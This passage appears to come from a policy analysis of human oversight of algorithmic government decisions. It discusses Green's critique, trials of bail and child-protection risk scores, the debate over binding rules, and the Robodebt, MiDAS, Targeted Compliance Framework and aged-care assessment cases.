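Recording a decision first takes time, because the official has to do the work that the software was meant to save. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent. A hurried official could also enter "no deduction" every time and wait for the software's answer, so the agency would also need to compare the first decisions with the payslips.

These tests can give different results for the same office. If the software is accurate and the official approves everything unread, a blind second review will mostly agree with him, but he will miss nearly all the planted errors. Recipients are not seriously harmed until something changes, such as a database that starts returning zeros. The agency could have learned beforehand from the planted-error test that nobody was likely to notice such a change.

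### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can make government algorithms more dangerous. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all these policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests people do this badly.

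People who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. US judges, for example, frequently detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explaining the algorithm may not help, because explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, so a judge who sees a risk score may think more about risk and less about other factors.

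If human oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it gives governments a false sense of security. They may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, believing that a person will catch its mistakes. When the algorithm harms someone, the blame can then fall on the frontline worker who approved the decision, although managers chose the system and set the workload.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk assessment called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and the court can't dismiss worries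 about the score's errors by saying it made no difference.

He applies similar reasoning to overrides. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than letting software decide alone or banning it from government. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The justification would be public, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had received democratic review and approval.

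### Replies to Green

The Allegheny study is the most direct challenge to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green mentions it, but contrasts it with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. A study of one county with experienced staff and good access to records can't outweigh all that evidence, but it does show that whether people can oversee algorithms depends on their working conditions, which an agency can change.

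The county's experience also weakens the dilemma Green draws from *Loomis*, because advice can change the outcome of close cases without deciding every case. The tool changed which calls workers investigated, yet they still rejected a third of its strongest recommendations.

Not every departure from a score is an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool measures only some of the things that matter in deciding whether to investigate. A worker might trust a high score and still close the call because a colleague investigated the family last week. Green argues that designers should add any essential consideration to the algorithm, or stop using it if they can't. That would rule out many systems, because designers cannot anticipate every reason for leniency, such as a benefits recipient being in hospital.

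The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can legitimise a bad system, but puts more faith in fixing the conditions under which people work. Its paper is not legal guidance. It lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong or misleading, and proposes measures to make oversight more effective. Several of them apply directly to the benefits agency:

| Wrong assumption | What can happen instead | A measure that would help |
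|---|---|---|
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | The official starts from the software's £240 | He records his own decision first |
| Staff have the authority to override | He fears trouble if the software proves right | Managers do not penalise overrides |
| Staff have the means to override | He can approve a deduction but not easily change it | The screen gives him the evidence and clear controls |
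| Staff know what to do | Nobody has told him when to reject a flag | Training includes common failures and how to respond |
| Staff are able to do the task | He loses concentration after hundreds of correct flags | Planted errors and enough time per file |
| Staff want to protect the people affected | His targets reward the number of deductions | Managers make preventing harm part of his job |
| Oversight can make up for a bad system | Subtle errors get past him | The agency tests and repairs the software before using it |

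The EDPS also proposes a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An agency using such a system would design its oversight as if the software were deciding alone. That would remove some of the reassurance Green objects to, because the agency could no longer cite its official's involvement as proof that the system was only advisory.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends making a system's decisions explainable, but it also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a misleading assumption. It cites research suggesting that simple explanations can reduce overreliance when a task is difficult. It also cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which limited but easily understood explanations of wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate. An agency would therefore have to test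 its explanations with its own staff, including on files where the software is wrong.

Better training and screens may also have little effect if staff share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that included experiments with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some received them from a system not designed to do so, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

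This supports Green's view that an organisation cannot leave fairness to the person reviewing the system's output. The EDPS also wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, to complement human oversight. Under such a review, the benefits agency would have to show, before it started making deductions, how many planted errors its officials caught. If they stopped only 60% of the wrong flags, the agency's own cost calculation would be a reason to refuse approval.

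## Whether algorithmic advice improves decisions about people

Suppose the benefits agency rechecks 1,000 files and finds that officials working alone got 120 wrong, officials who saw the software's recommendation got 100 wrong, and the software alone would have got 90 wrong. The advice helped the officials, but they still made more errors than the software. Supporters of human review and supporters of automation could therefore both cite these results accurately.

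Neither comparison shows what would happen if the agency made the recommendations binding. The software made its 90 errors on files that officials had prepared for their own use. If officials no longer made the decisions, they might stop asking recipients for payslips, and the software would have worse data. To compare advice with enforcement, the agency would have to run both.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, separates the question of how advice affects judges from the question of whether algorithms predict better than people. It concludes that advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Its framework has no third category for binding rules.

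### The pretrial trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and his co-authors, first described a trial in which they gave the judge a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the three scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

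Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. Their counts give these rates:

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge demanded bail when the recommendation was bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge demanded bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |
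| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

So the advice changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did. To find out whether the new choices were better, the researchers had to deal with the *selective labels* problem, which is that the court learns whether someone would come back without bail only if the judge releases them without it.

Randomisation solves this problem for the first comparison. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would return to court if released. The judge releases 650 people who return in the group without the assessment, and 630 in the group with it. So 20 more people in the group with the assessment must have faced bail they didn't need, whatever the unknown number is.

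Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the assessment, and their estimates were fairly precise. They also calculated that it would have been best to show the judge the recommendation only for people with high scores on all three risks, but even that policy would have cut errors by about one percentage point.

The researchers could not measure the score alone as exactly, because the judge made the final decision in every case. In the group without the assessment, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended bail, so their behaviour after release is known. The judge demanded bail from another 89 whom the formula would have released, and how they would have behaved without bail is unknown. Suppose 95% of the 195 committed no violent crime. Judged by violent crime alone, following the formula would have added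 about 185 unnecessary demands for bail and removed at most 89. The researchers reasoned this way to calculate a range for each result.

Even with this uncertainty, the score alone led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The researchers found no clear difference in how often each led to the release of someone who then got into trouble. For violent crime, the judge did better if one unnecessary demand for bail counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as one release followed by a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the score alone at any value from 0.01 to 100.

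But this comparison mixes the quality of the score with the strictness of the formula. The formula recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Only 5% of people went on to commit a new violent crime, so a stricter rule would produce more false alarms on that measure even if it ranked people better than the judge did. A county that wanted a binding rule could set the formula to require bail for only the riskiest quarter, but the published comparison doesn't show how that rule would have performed.

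The definition of an error is also incomplete, because it counts demanding bail as correct even when the person would miss court with or without it. The researchers acknowledge this and say that counting only cases in which bail would make a difference requires stronger assumptions.

In the same 2024 paper, the researchers gave the case details to Llama 3, an early open-source language model, and asked it to decide. It too set unnecessary bail far more often than the judge did. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

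### The child-protection trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. About 170 social workers took part, while the Dane County study evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected households, a team could look up each child's score from 1 to 20. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The chance was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The tool did not propose a decision, and the teams were free to ignore it. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who later visited the families did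 not receive it.

Children in the group without the score had an average of 0.166 later hospital admissions involving an injury. Access to the score reduced this by 0.034, or 21%. The evidence is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). Access to the score also lowered an index of six hospital measures associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but not the method of combining them, though other methods gave similar results.

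Workers achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports in both groups and did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Among the children they investigated, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. The children they did not investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards than their counterparts in the other group.

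The teams' notes suggest an explanation. Workers with the score wrote more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. The score summarised family history that they would otherwise have had to piece together from old records, which may have left them more attention for the new report. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. If this explanation is right, the benefits agency might gain more from a clear summary of the cleaner's pay dates than from a proposed deduction of £240.

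The trial also provided some evidence that the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Without the score, workers were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, and with it the rates were similar. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 of them.

Grimon and Mills then estimated what an automated system would have done. They took the children in the group without the score, ranked them by risk and assumed the system would investigate the top 30%. Where the system's choices matched the workers', the hospital records already showed the result. For children only the workers had investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children only the algorithm would have picked, they tried a range of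 possible benefits from an investigation.

They conclude in their abstract that workers with the score would outperform automation, but in their own estimates of harm to children, the difference between the two was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since they had given the algorithm the benefit of the doubt, a tie still counts somewhat in the workers' favour. The gap in fairness was clearer, because the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without it.

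A narrower rule might require an investigation only for the highest scores. In the group without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom workers had not investigated had average harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm, compared with about 0.1 in the group with the tool. So a binding rule might have helped a good deal before the county introduced the score, but workers who used the score at their own discretion had already obtained most of that benefit.

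### Child-protection studies from 2026

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors used the score more directly. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

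Later reports may have fallen because children were safer, but some of the fall could come from the foster care placements themselves, since a child in care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. New reports are also a rough measure of harm. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, explains that the county stopped predicting them with its tool because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. In Colorado, access to the score had no detectable effect on new reports even though hospital visits fell.

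Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a natural experiment in a large county in the western United States, where a technical fault let screening teams see the risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. They compared about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to assign some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive assessment. It made no difference for high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had some interest in a favourable result, but the reported effects are small.

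All three child-protection studies compare people who have algorithmic advice with people who don't. Only Grimon and Mills also estimate what the algorithm would have done on its own.

### Kentucky's judges

The effect of advice on judges can also fade. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson examined what happened after Kentucky made pretrial risk assessments mandatory but left judges free to depart from them. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to pay bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

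A short trial could have missed this. If the benefits agency tested its software for three months, it might find that officials stopped many more wrong deductions, then base its plans on a benefit that would be half as large a few years later. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who also studied Virginia, conclude that the effects of risk assessments depend crucially on how judges use them.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. This is normally difficult because agencies introduce both at once. But Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works. When the state later added recommendations, judges received them in only some cases.

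A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Judges already had the score, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it only helped them predict how someone would behave. Albright suggests that judges face milder consequences for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the official recommendation was release.

In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. We can't tell from the score alone whether the judges had some other relevant reason in those cases. But the result means that judges could still treat two people with the same recommendation differently.

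Judges can also cite scores selectively to justify punitive conditions before trial, as *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found through interviews in four large US criminal courts. The benefits official could similarly cite the software when he approves a deduction and his own experience when he rejects one.

### The case for binding rules

If people make poor use of good advice, the agency could stop letting them choose. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made an influential version of this argument about bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They compared judges with an algorithm by using differences in how strict the judges were.

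In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 800, and 140 miss court. An algorithm then starts with the lenient judge's 900 and detains the 100 with the highest risk scores. If those 100 include 60 of the people who missed court, the remaining 800 include the other 120. The algorithm releases as many people as the strict judge, and 20 fewer of them miss court. This comparison holds the release rate constant, which the Dane County comparison did not.

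In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than random. Their overrides should have beaten chance if the judges were improving decisions by using things they could see in the courtroom and a computer couldn't, which is a common argument for discretion.

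Angelova and colleagues also report that the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court could therefore let only those judges override it, but the court would need enough of each judge's past cases to tell skill from luck, and a newly appointed judge would have none. A supporter of binding rules can add that defendants can't choose one of the better judges.

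Binding rules would also treat like cases alike, whichever official received the file, and officials could not cite a rule only when it suited them. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that legality suffers if an outcome depends on the inclinations of whoever gets the case. With a binding rule, Albright's two defendants would have received the same bail decision.

If a legislature decides that fewer people should have to pay bail, and judges gradually return to their old habits, the judges have in effect reversed the legislature's policy without a vote. A binding rule stays in force until someone openly changes it. Critics can also examine it in advance, which they can't do with the private standards of 170 social workers. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk assessments in sentencing varied widely, so a defendant's lawyer may not know whether the score will affect the sentence.

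### Replies to the case for binding rules

What an algorithm predicts may differ from what an official is trying to achieve. A pretrial score predicts missed court dates and new crimes, but a judge may also care that a defendant would lose her job in jail or that any new offence would be minor rather than violent. If he releases her despite a slightly higher risk, a study of misconduct may count his decision as a mistake. In the benefits agency, the software might learn from past cases in which people repaid the money. If many of them repaid because they didn't know they could appeal, it would partly be predicting who will repay without appealing.

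This objection is weaker when overrides are close to random, since the overrides of a judge with a consistent second goal should show a pattern. A legislature could also write additional goals into the rule, but it would have to decide in advance how much a lost job should count against a missed court date, which judges now decide case by case.

Missing data cause a different problem. The method in the bail example can test what happens if an algorithm detains some of the people whom a lenient judge released, because their behaviour is known, but it can't test the release of people whom every judge detained. Suppose judges always detained defendants who threatened a witness in court, and the records didn't mention the threats. Released defendants with the same criminal histories might look safe, so the algorithm would recommend releasing the ones who had made threats. A judge could stop this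 if the recommendation were advice rather than a binding rule.

Some relevant facts never reach the model. The Colorado score left out the allegation in the new report because the county did not upload that text to the state servers. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, although state law required an investigation. A child with a long history could get a score of 20 even when the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Following the scores would therefore mean treating different cases the same way.

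The agency could add exceptions to a binding rule, but it can't foresee every situation that needs one. Letting officials refuse a deduction for "exceptional circumstances" would give them back most of their discretion. Otherwise, the first recipients with each new problem will lose money before the agency writes an exception.

Elections offer a partial test of what happens when judges follow recommendations more closely. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the recommendations more often seems to have put more people in jail without much benefit to the public. However, the judges were responding to voters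 rather than to a binding rule, and the result covers only recommendations to detain.

### Advice against enforcement

None of these studies ran advisory and enforcing versions of the same system side by side. In Dane County and Colorado, researchers used records of cases that people had handled to calculate what decisions the score would have produced. Kentucky's judges and the judges facing re-election could depart from the recommendations. Allegheny County's "mandatory" label came closer to enforcement, but a supervisor could still approve an exception.

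The law is one reason for the gap. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the legal grounds for an investigation did not always match a high score. In the benefits agency, a trial of automatic deductions would also take money from people the software had wrongly flagged, without giving them a choice of group.

The agency could run a safer trial on decisions that favour the recipient. It could randomly divide its least suspicious flags into two groups. The software would close flags in the first group automatically and recommend closing those in the second, where an official would decide. Specialists would later check a sample from both groups without knowing which group each flag came from. A wrong closure would let an overpayment continue, and some recipients might have to repay more later unless the agency wrote off the difference.

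Such a trial would directly measure what the official adds to those files, including any good flags he saves and any needless investigations he starts. It would not show whether automatic deductions are safe, because the flags would be weaker and the mistakes would mostly cost the agency money. It would also need a large sample, since the Colorado trial of 4,681 children still left some doubt about a 21% fall in injuries, and a long run, since the judges in Kentucky took years to return to their old habits.

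## Government systems that enforced without a working gate

An agency can test its policy gate before the agency takes any money. Officials in Michigan and Australia did not learn that their gates didn't work until the software had begun to act on people. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Targeted Compliance Framework cost people income. The Integrated Assessment Tool, which is still in use, determines how much home care an older Australian can get.

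| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Targeted Compliance Framework | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declared income did not match averaged tax records | A claimant's account did not match an employer's | A third missed obligation in the "penalty zone" | An older person's assessment for home care |
| Where a person could intervene | Recipients could send in old payslips | Claimants could answer a questionnaire | Staff judged the excuse but not the cancellation | Assessors enter the answers but cannot change the result |
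| What went wrong | An average stood in for proof of a debt | Software treated discrepancies and silence as fraud | Nobody used the discretion that the law required | Nobody can correct a result at the assessment |
| How long it lasted | 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | April 2022 to July 2024 | Since November 2025 |
| Who found it | Recipients, tribunal members and legal aid lawyers | Claimants and their lawyers | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | Frontline workers, families and advocates |

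### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, had long compared the income people declared with their tax records. When the two did not match, its staff could ask an employer for pay records before deciding whether the person owed anything. From 2016 the agency left most of this work to software and the recipients. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

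A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax record usually gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and lives on benefits for the other half. He truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

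Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but it is most often wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

Centrelink asked recipients to confirm or correct the figures. If the man sent his payslips, the software could use his real earnings. If he did not reply, it calculated a debt from the average, even though the earnings might be several years old and the warehouse might have closed. This reversed the burden of proof, because a creditor normally has to prove the debt. A deny-biased gate would have blocked the debt when the payslips were missing.

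Recipients could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside a debt because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. He ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal these rulings or apply their reasoning to other people's debts, and the software went on producing debts by the same method. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at Carney's level, so another recipient's lawyer might never have heard of them.

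An outside check is much weaker if the people it examines give it false information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* records that the office, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the scheme in 2017 and followed up in April 2019. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that another had intentionally misled a second department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee.

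The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did".

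### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it used to accuse people of fraud as well as to charge them for overpayments. The system checked old and current claims by comparing what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. One of its methods spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so it could make the same mistake as Robodebt.

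When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking after returning to work. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the file. But failing to answer is poor evidence of fraud, which means deliberately giving false information. An employer may have typed the wrong date, or the claimant may have moved house.

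The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving US$1,000 might have to pay US$5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had a right to appeal, but someone who had never seen the finding could easily miss the deadline. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. By then, claimants and their lawyers had challenged the system in federal court.

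The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reported the results in 2017. Software alone had made about 40,200 of the findings, and about 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 others, and about 44% of those were wrong. "Wrong" means that the finding of fraud did not stand. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have owed the agency an ordinary repayment.

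The error rate was roughly half as high in cases handled by staff, but the agency did not choose those cases at random, so the difference may not be due to staff review. Claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to get a person's attention, and a file with an answer in it is easier to judge. Staff may also have received cases with stronger evidence from the start. Either would produce a gap between the two groups even if staff review had not reduced errors.

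Involving staff in the automated cases would have prevented about 16,500 false findings if staff involvement accounted for the whole gap of 41 percentage points, and none if differences between the cases did. The review does not establish where in this range the true number falls. But the error rate was still 44% when staff were involved. That is far too high for accusations of fraud, so involving staff was clearly not enough to make a working gate.

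### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive income support while looking for work usually have to carry out tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who don't. Employment service companies, called providers, set most of the tasks and record many of the failures. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their requirements, they enter the penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. The third failure ends the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

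The framework therefore had several human checks. Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the official to reduce or cancel the payment if there was no excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official who found no excuse also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response. A penalty might not be right if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

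Nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse. The officials did not consider the new question either. They examined every file but decided only whether the excuse was good enough. In the invented agency's gate, the equivalent would be checking the payslips and then skipping authorisation. If an auditor had asked whether an official had reviewed each case, the true answer would have been yes.

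The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, believed that the new wording only described what officials already did. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" while the bill was in draft, then accepted DEWR's view that nothing would change. (The next section covers what happens when agencies divide responsibility in this way.)

Routine testing did not reveal the fault. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show that it had tested the software against the law. Software can pass such a test even when the business rules are out of date. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

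A tester working from the statute would have needed only to open an invented file, record that the person had no excuse, and then try to record a decision not to cancel. The attempt would have failed on the first day the new law applied.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while they were advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks it had enough information to pause them by March, and that by waiting it passed the risk to job seekers. He does not say that it should have paused them in September, when the legal risk was still uncertain.

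DEWR had good reason to want reliable advice before suspending part of a law, but it could have made the cancellations provisional while it waited. Officials would have recorded that a person had no excuse and left the payment unchanged until the lawyers had finished. If the practice had turned out to be lawful, some people would have received a penalty a few months late. Because the department did not do this, people on very low incomes lost a month's money under a practice that turned out to be unlawful.

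#### How many people lost their payments

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of two reports, counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Press figures are higher. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* appears to add 45 people whose payments the software cancelled after the pause. According to the first report, those 45 lost their payments under a different section of the law, which DEWR did not pause until 24 September 2024.

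The Guardian published a far larger figure of more than 300,000 people. The second report mentions this analysis in a footnote about cancellations under that other section but does not adopt its figure. The best-supported count for the missing discretion is therefore 964, though faults in the framework may have harmed more people. For example, DEWR's technical staff had already found an error in 2020 that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long.

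First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the software unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or trouble with reading. The comparison doesn't show where the disparity arose, because the providers' demerits, the excuse decisions and earlier penalties could all have contributed before the software cancelled anything.

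An official who used the discretion properly might still have cancelled some of the 964 people's payments. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the process unfair because it made people search for old records to prove further losses that the department's own error had caused.

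As a second safeguard, the 2022 act required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. After the Robodebt commission reported, the department postponed the framework so that its rules would match a government-wide policy on automated decisions. More than three years after the act, it had still not issued any rules. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued them and changed them later.

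The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the computer system in June 2025. According to the first report, Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. Adding one screen for the missing discretion would therefore not have made the rest of the system safe.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

When Australia's aged-care assessors disagree with their software, the law does not let them act on the disagreement. Since November 2025, the Support at Home programme has paid for help that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

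The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm that sets the funding level as rules-based, and the health department insists that the system is not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025). An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can't change it, whether a learned model or a written formula produced it.

The eight funding levels range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an April 2026 commentary in Hindustan Times, estimates that a result one level too high or too low changes a person's support by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. At the lower end, someone might lose a few hours of cleaning and shopping each week, while at the upper end a family may have to give up paid work to provide the care.

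Assessors originally expected to have the final say. According to HelloCare, the department told them in its May 2025 guide that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had override buttons. The department removed this power before the launch. Officials were still preparing "dot points on override" in mid-October, according to emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, has said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

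An assessor still uses her judgement when she records a person's answers, prepares a support plan and approves some services. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, she can't replace the automated decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even if she thinks it is clinically inappropriate. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite her considerable needs.

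#### The Ombudsman's findings

Concerns from care providers and the public reached Parliament in February 2026, when independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026) reports her complaint that experienced clinicians could not override the software. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April, as the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) notes.

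He published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department had not explained publicly how assessment answers produce a result, and it had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. Those two called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, public access to the rules behind automated decisions, and a body to audit them.

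The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. If so, a family could find out which answer put their mother on a lower level and whether the assessor entered it correctly.

He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This complicates the case for overrides, because an unqualified assessor could make a correct result worse. The department would have to fix its supervision of assessors as well as give them more power.

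The Ombudsman also wrote that the department had not understood important parts of the rules it had drawn up, and perhaps still did not, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that the officials responsible for assessments can substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests.

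#### The case for consistency

The department's main defence is that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This deserves weight, because if assessors could freely override the result, an older person with a generous assessor or a persuasive relative at the interview might get more help than someone with the same needs. The extra help would also need funding. Raising 1,000 people by one level would cost between A$5.3 million and A$20 million a year on the commentary's figures, and more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026.

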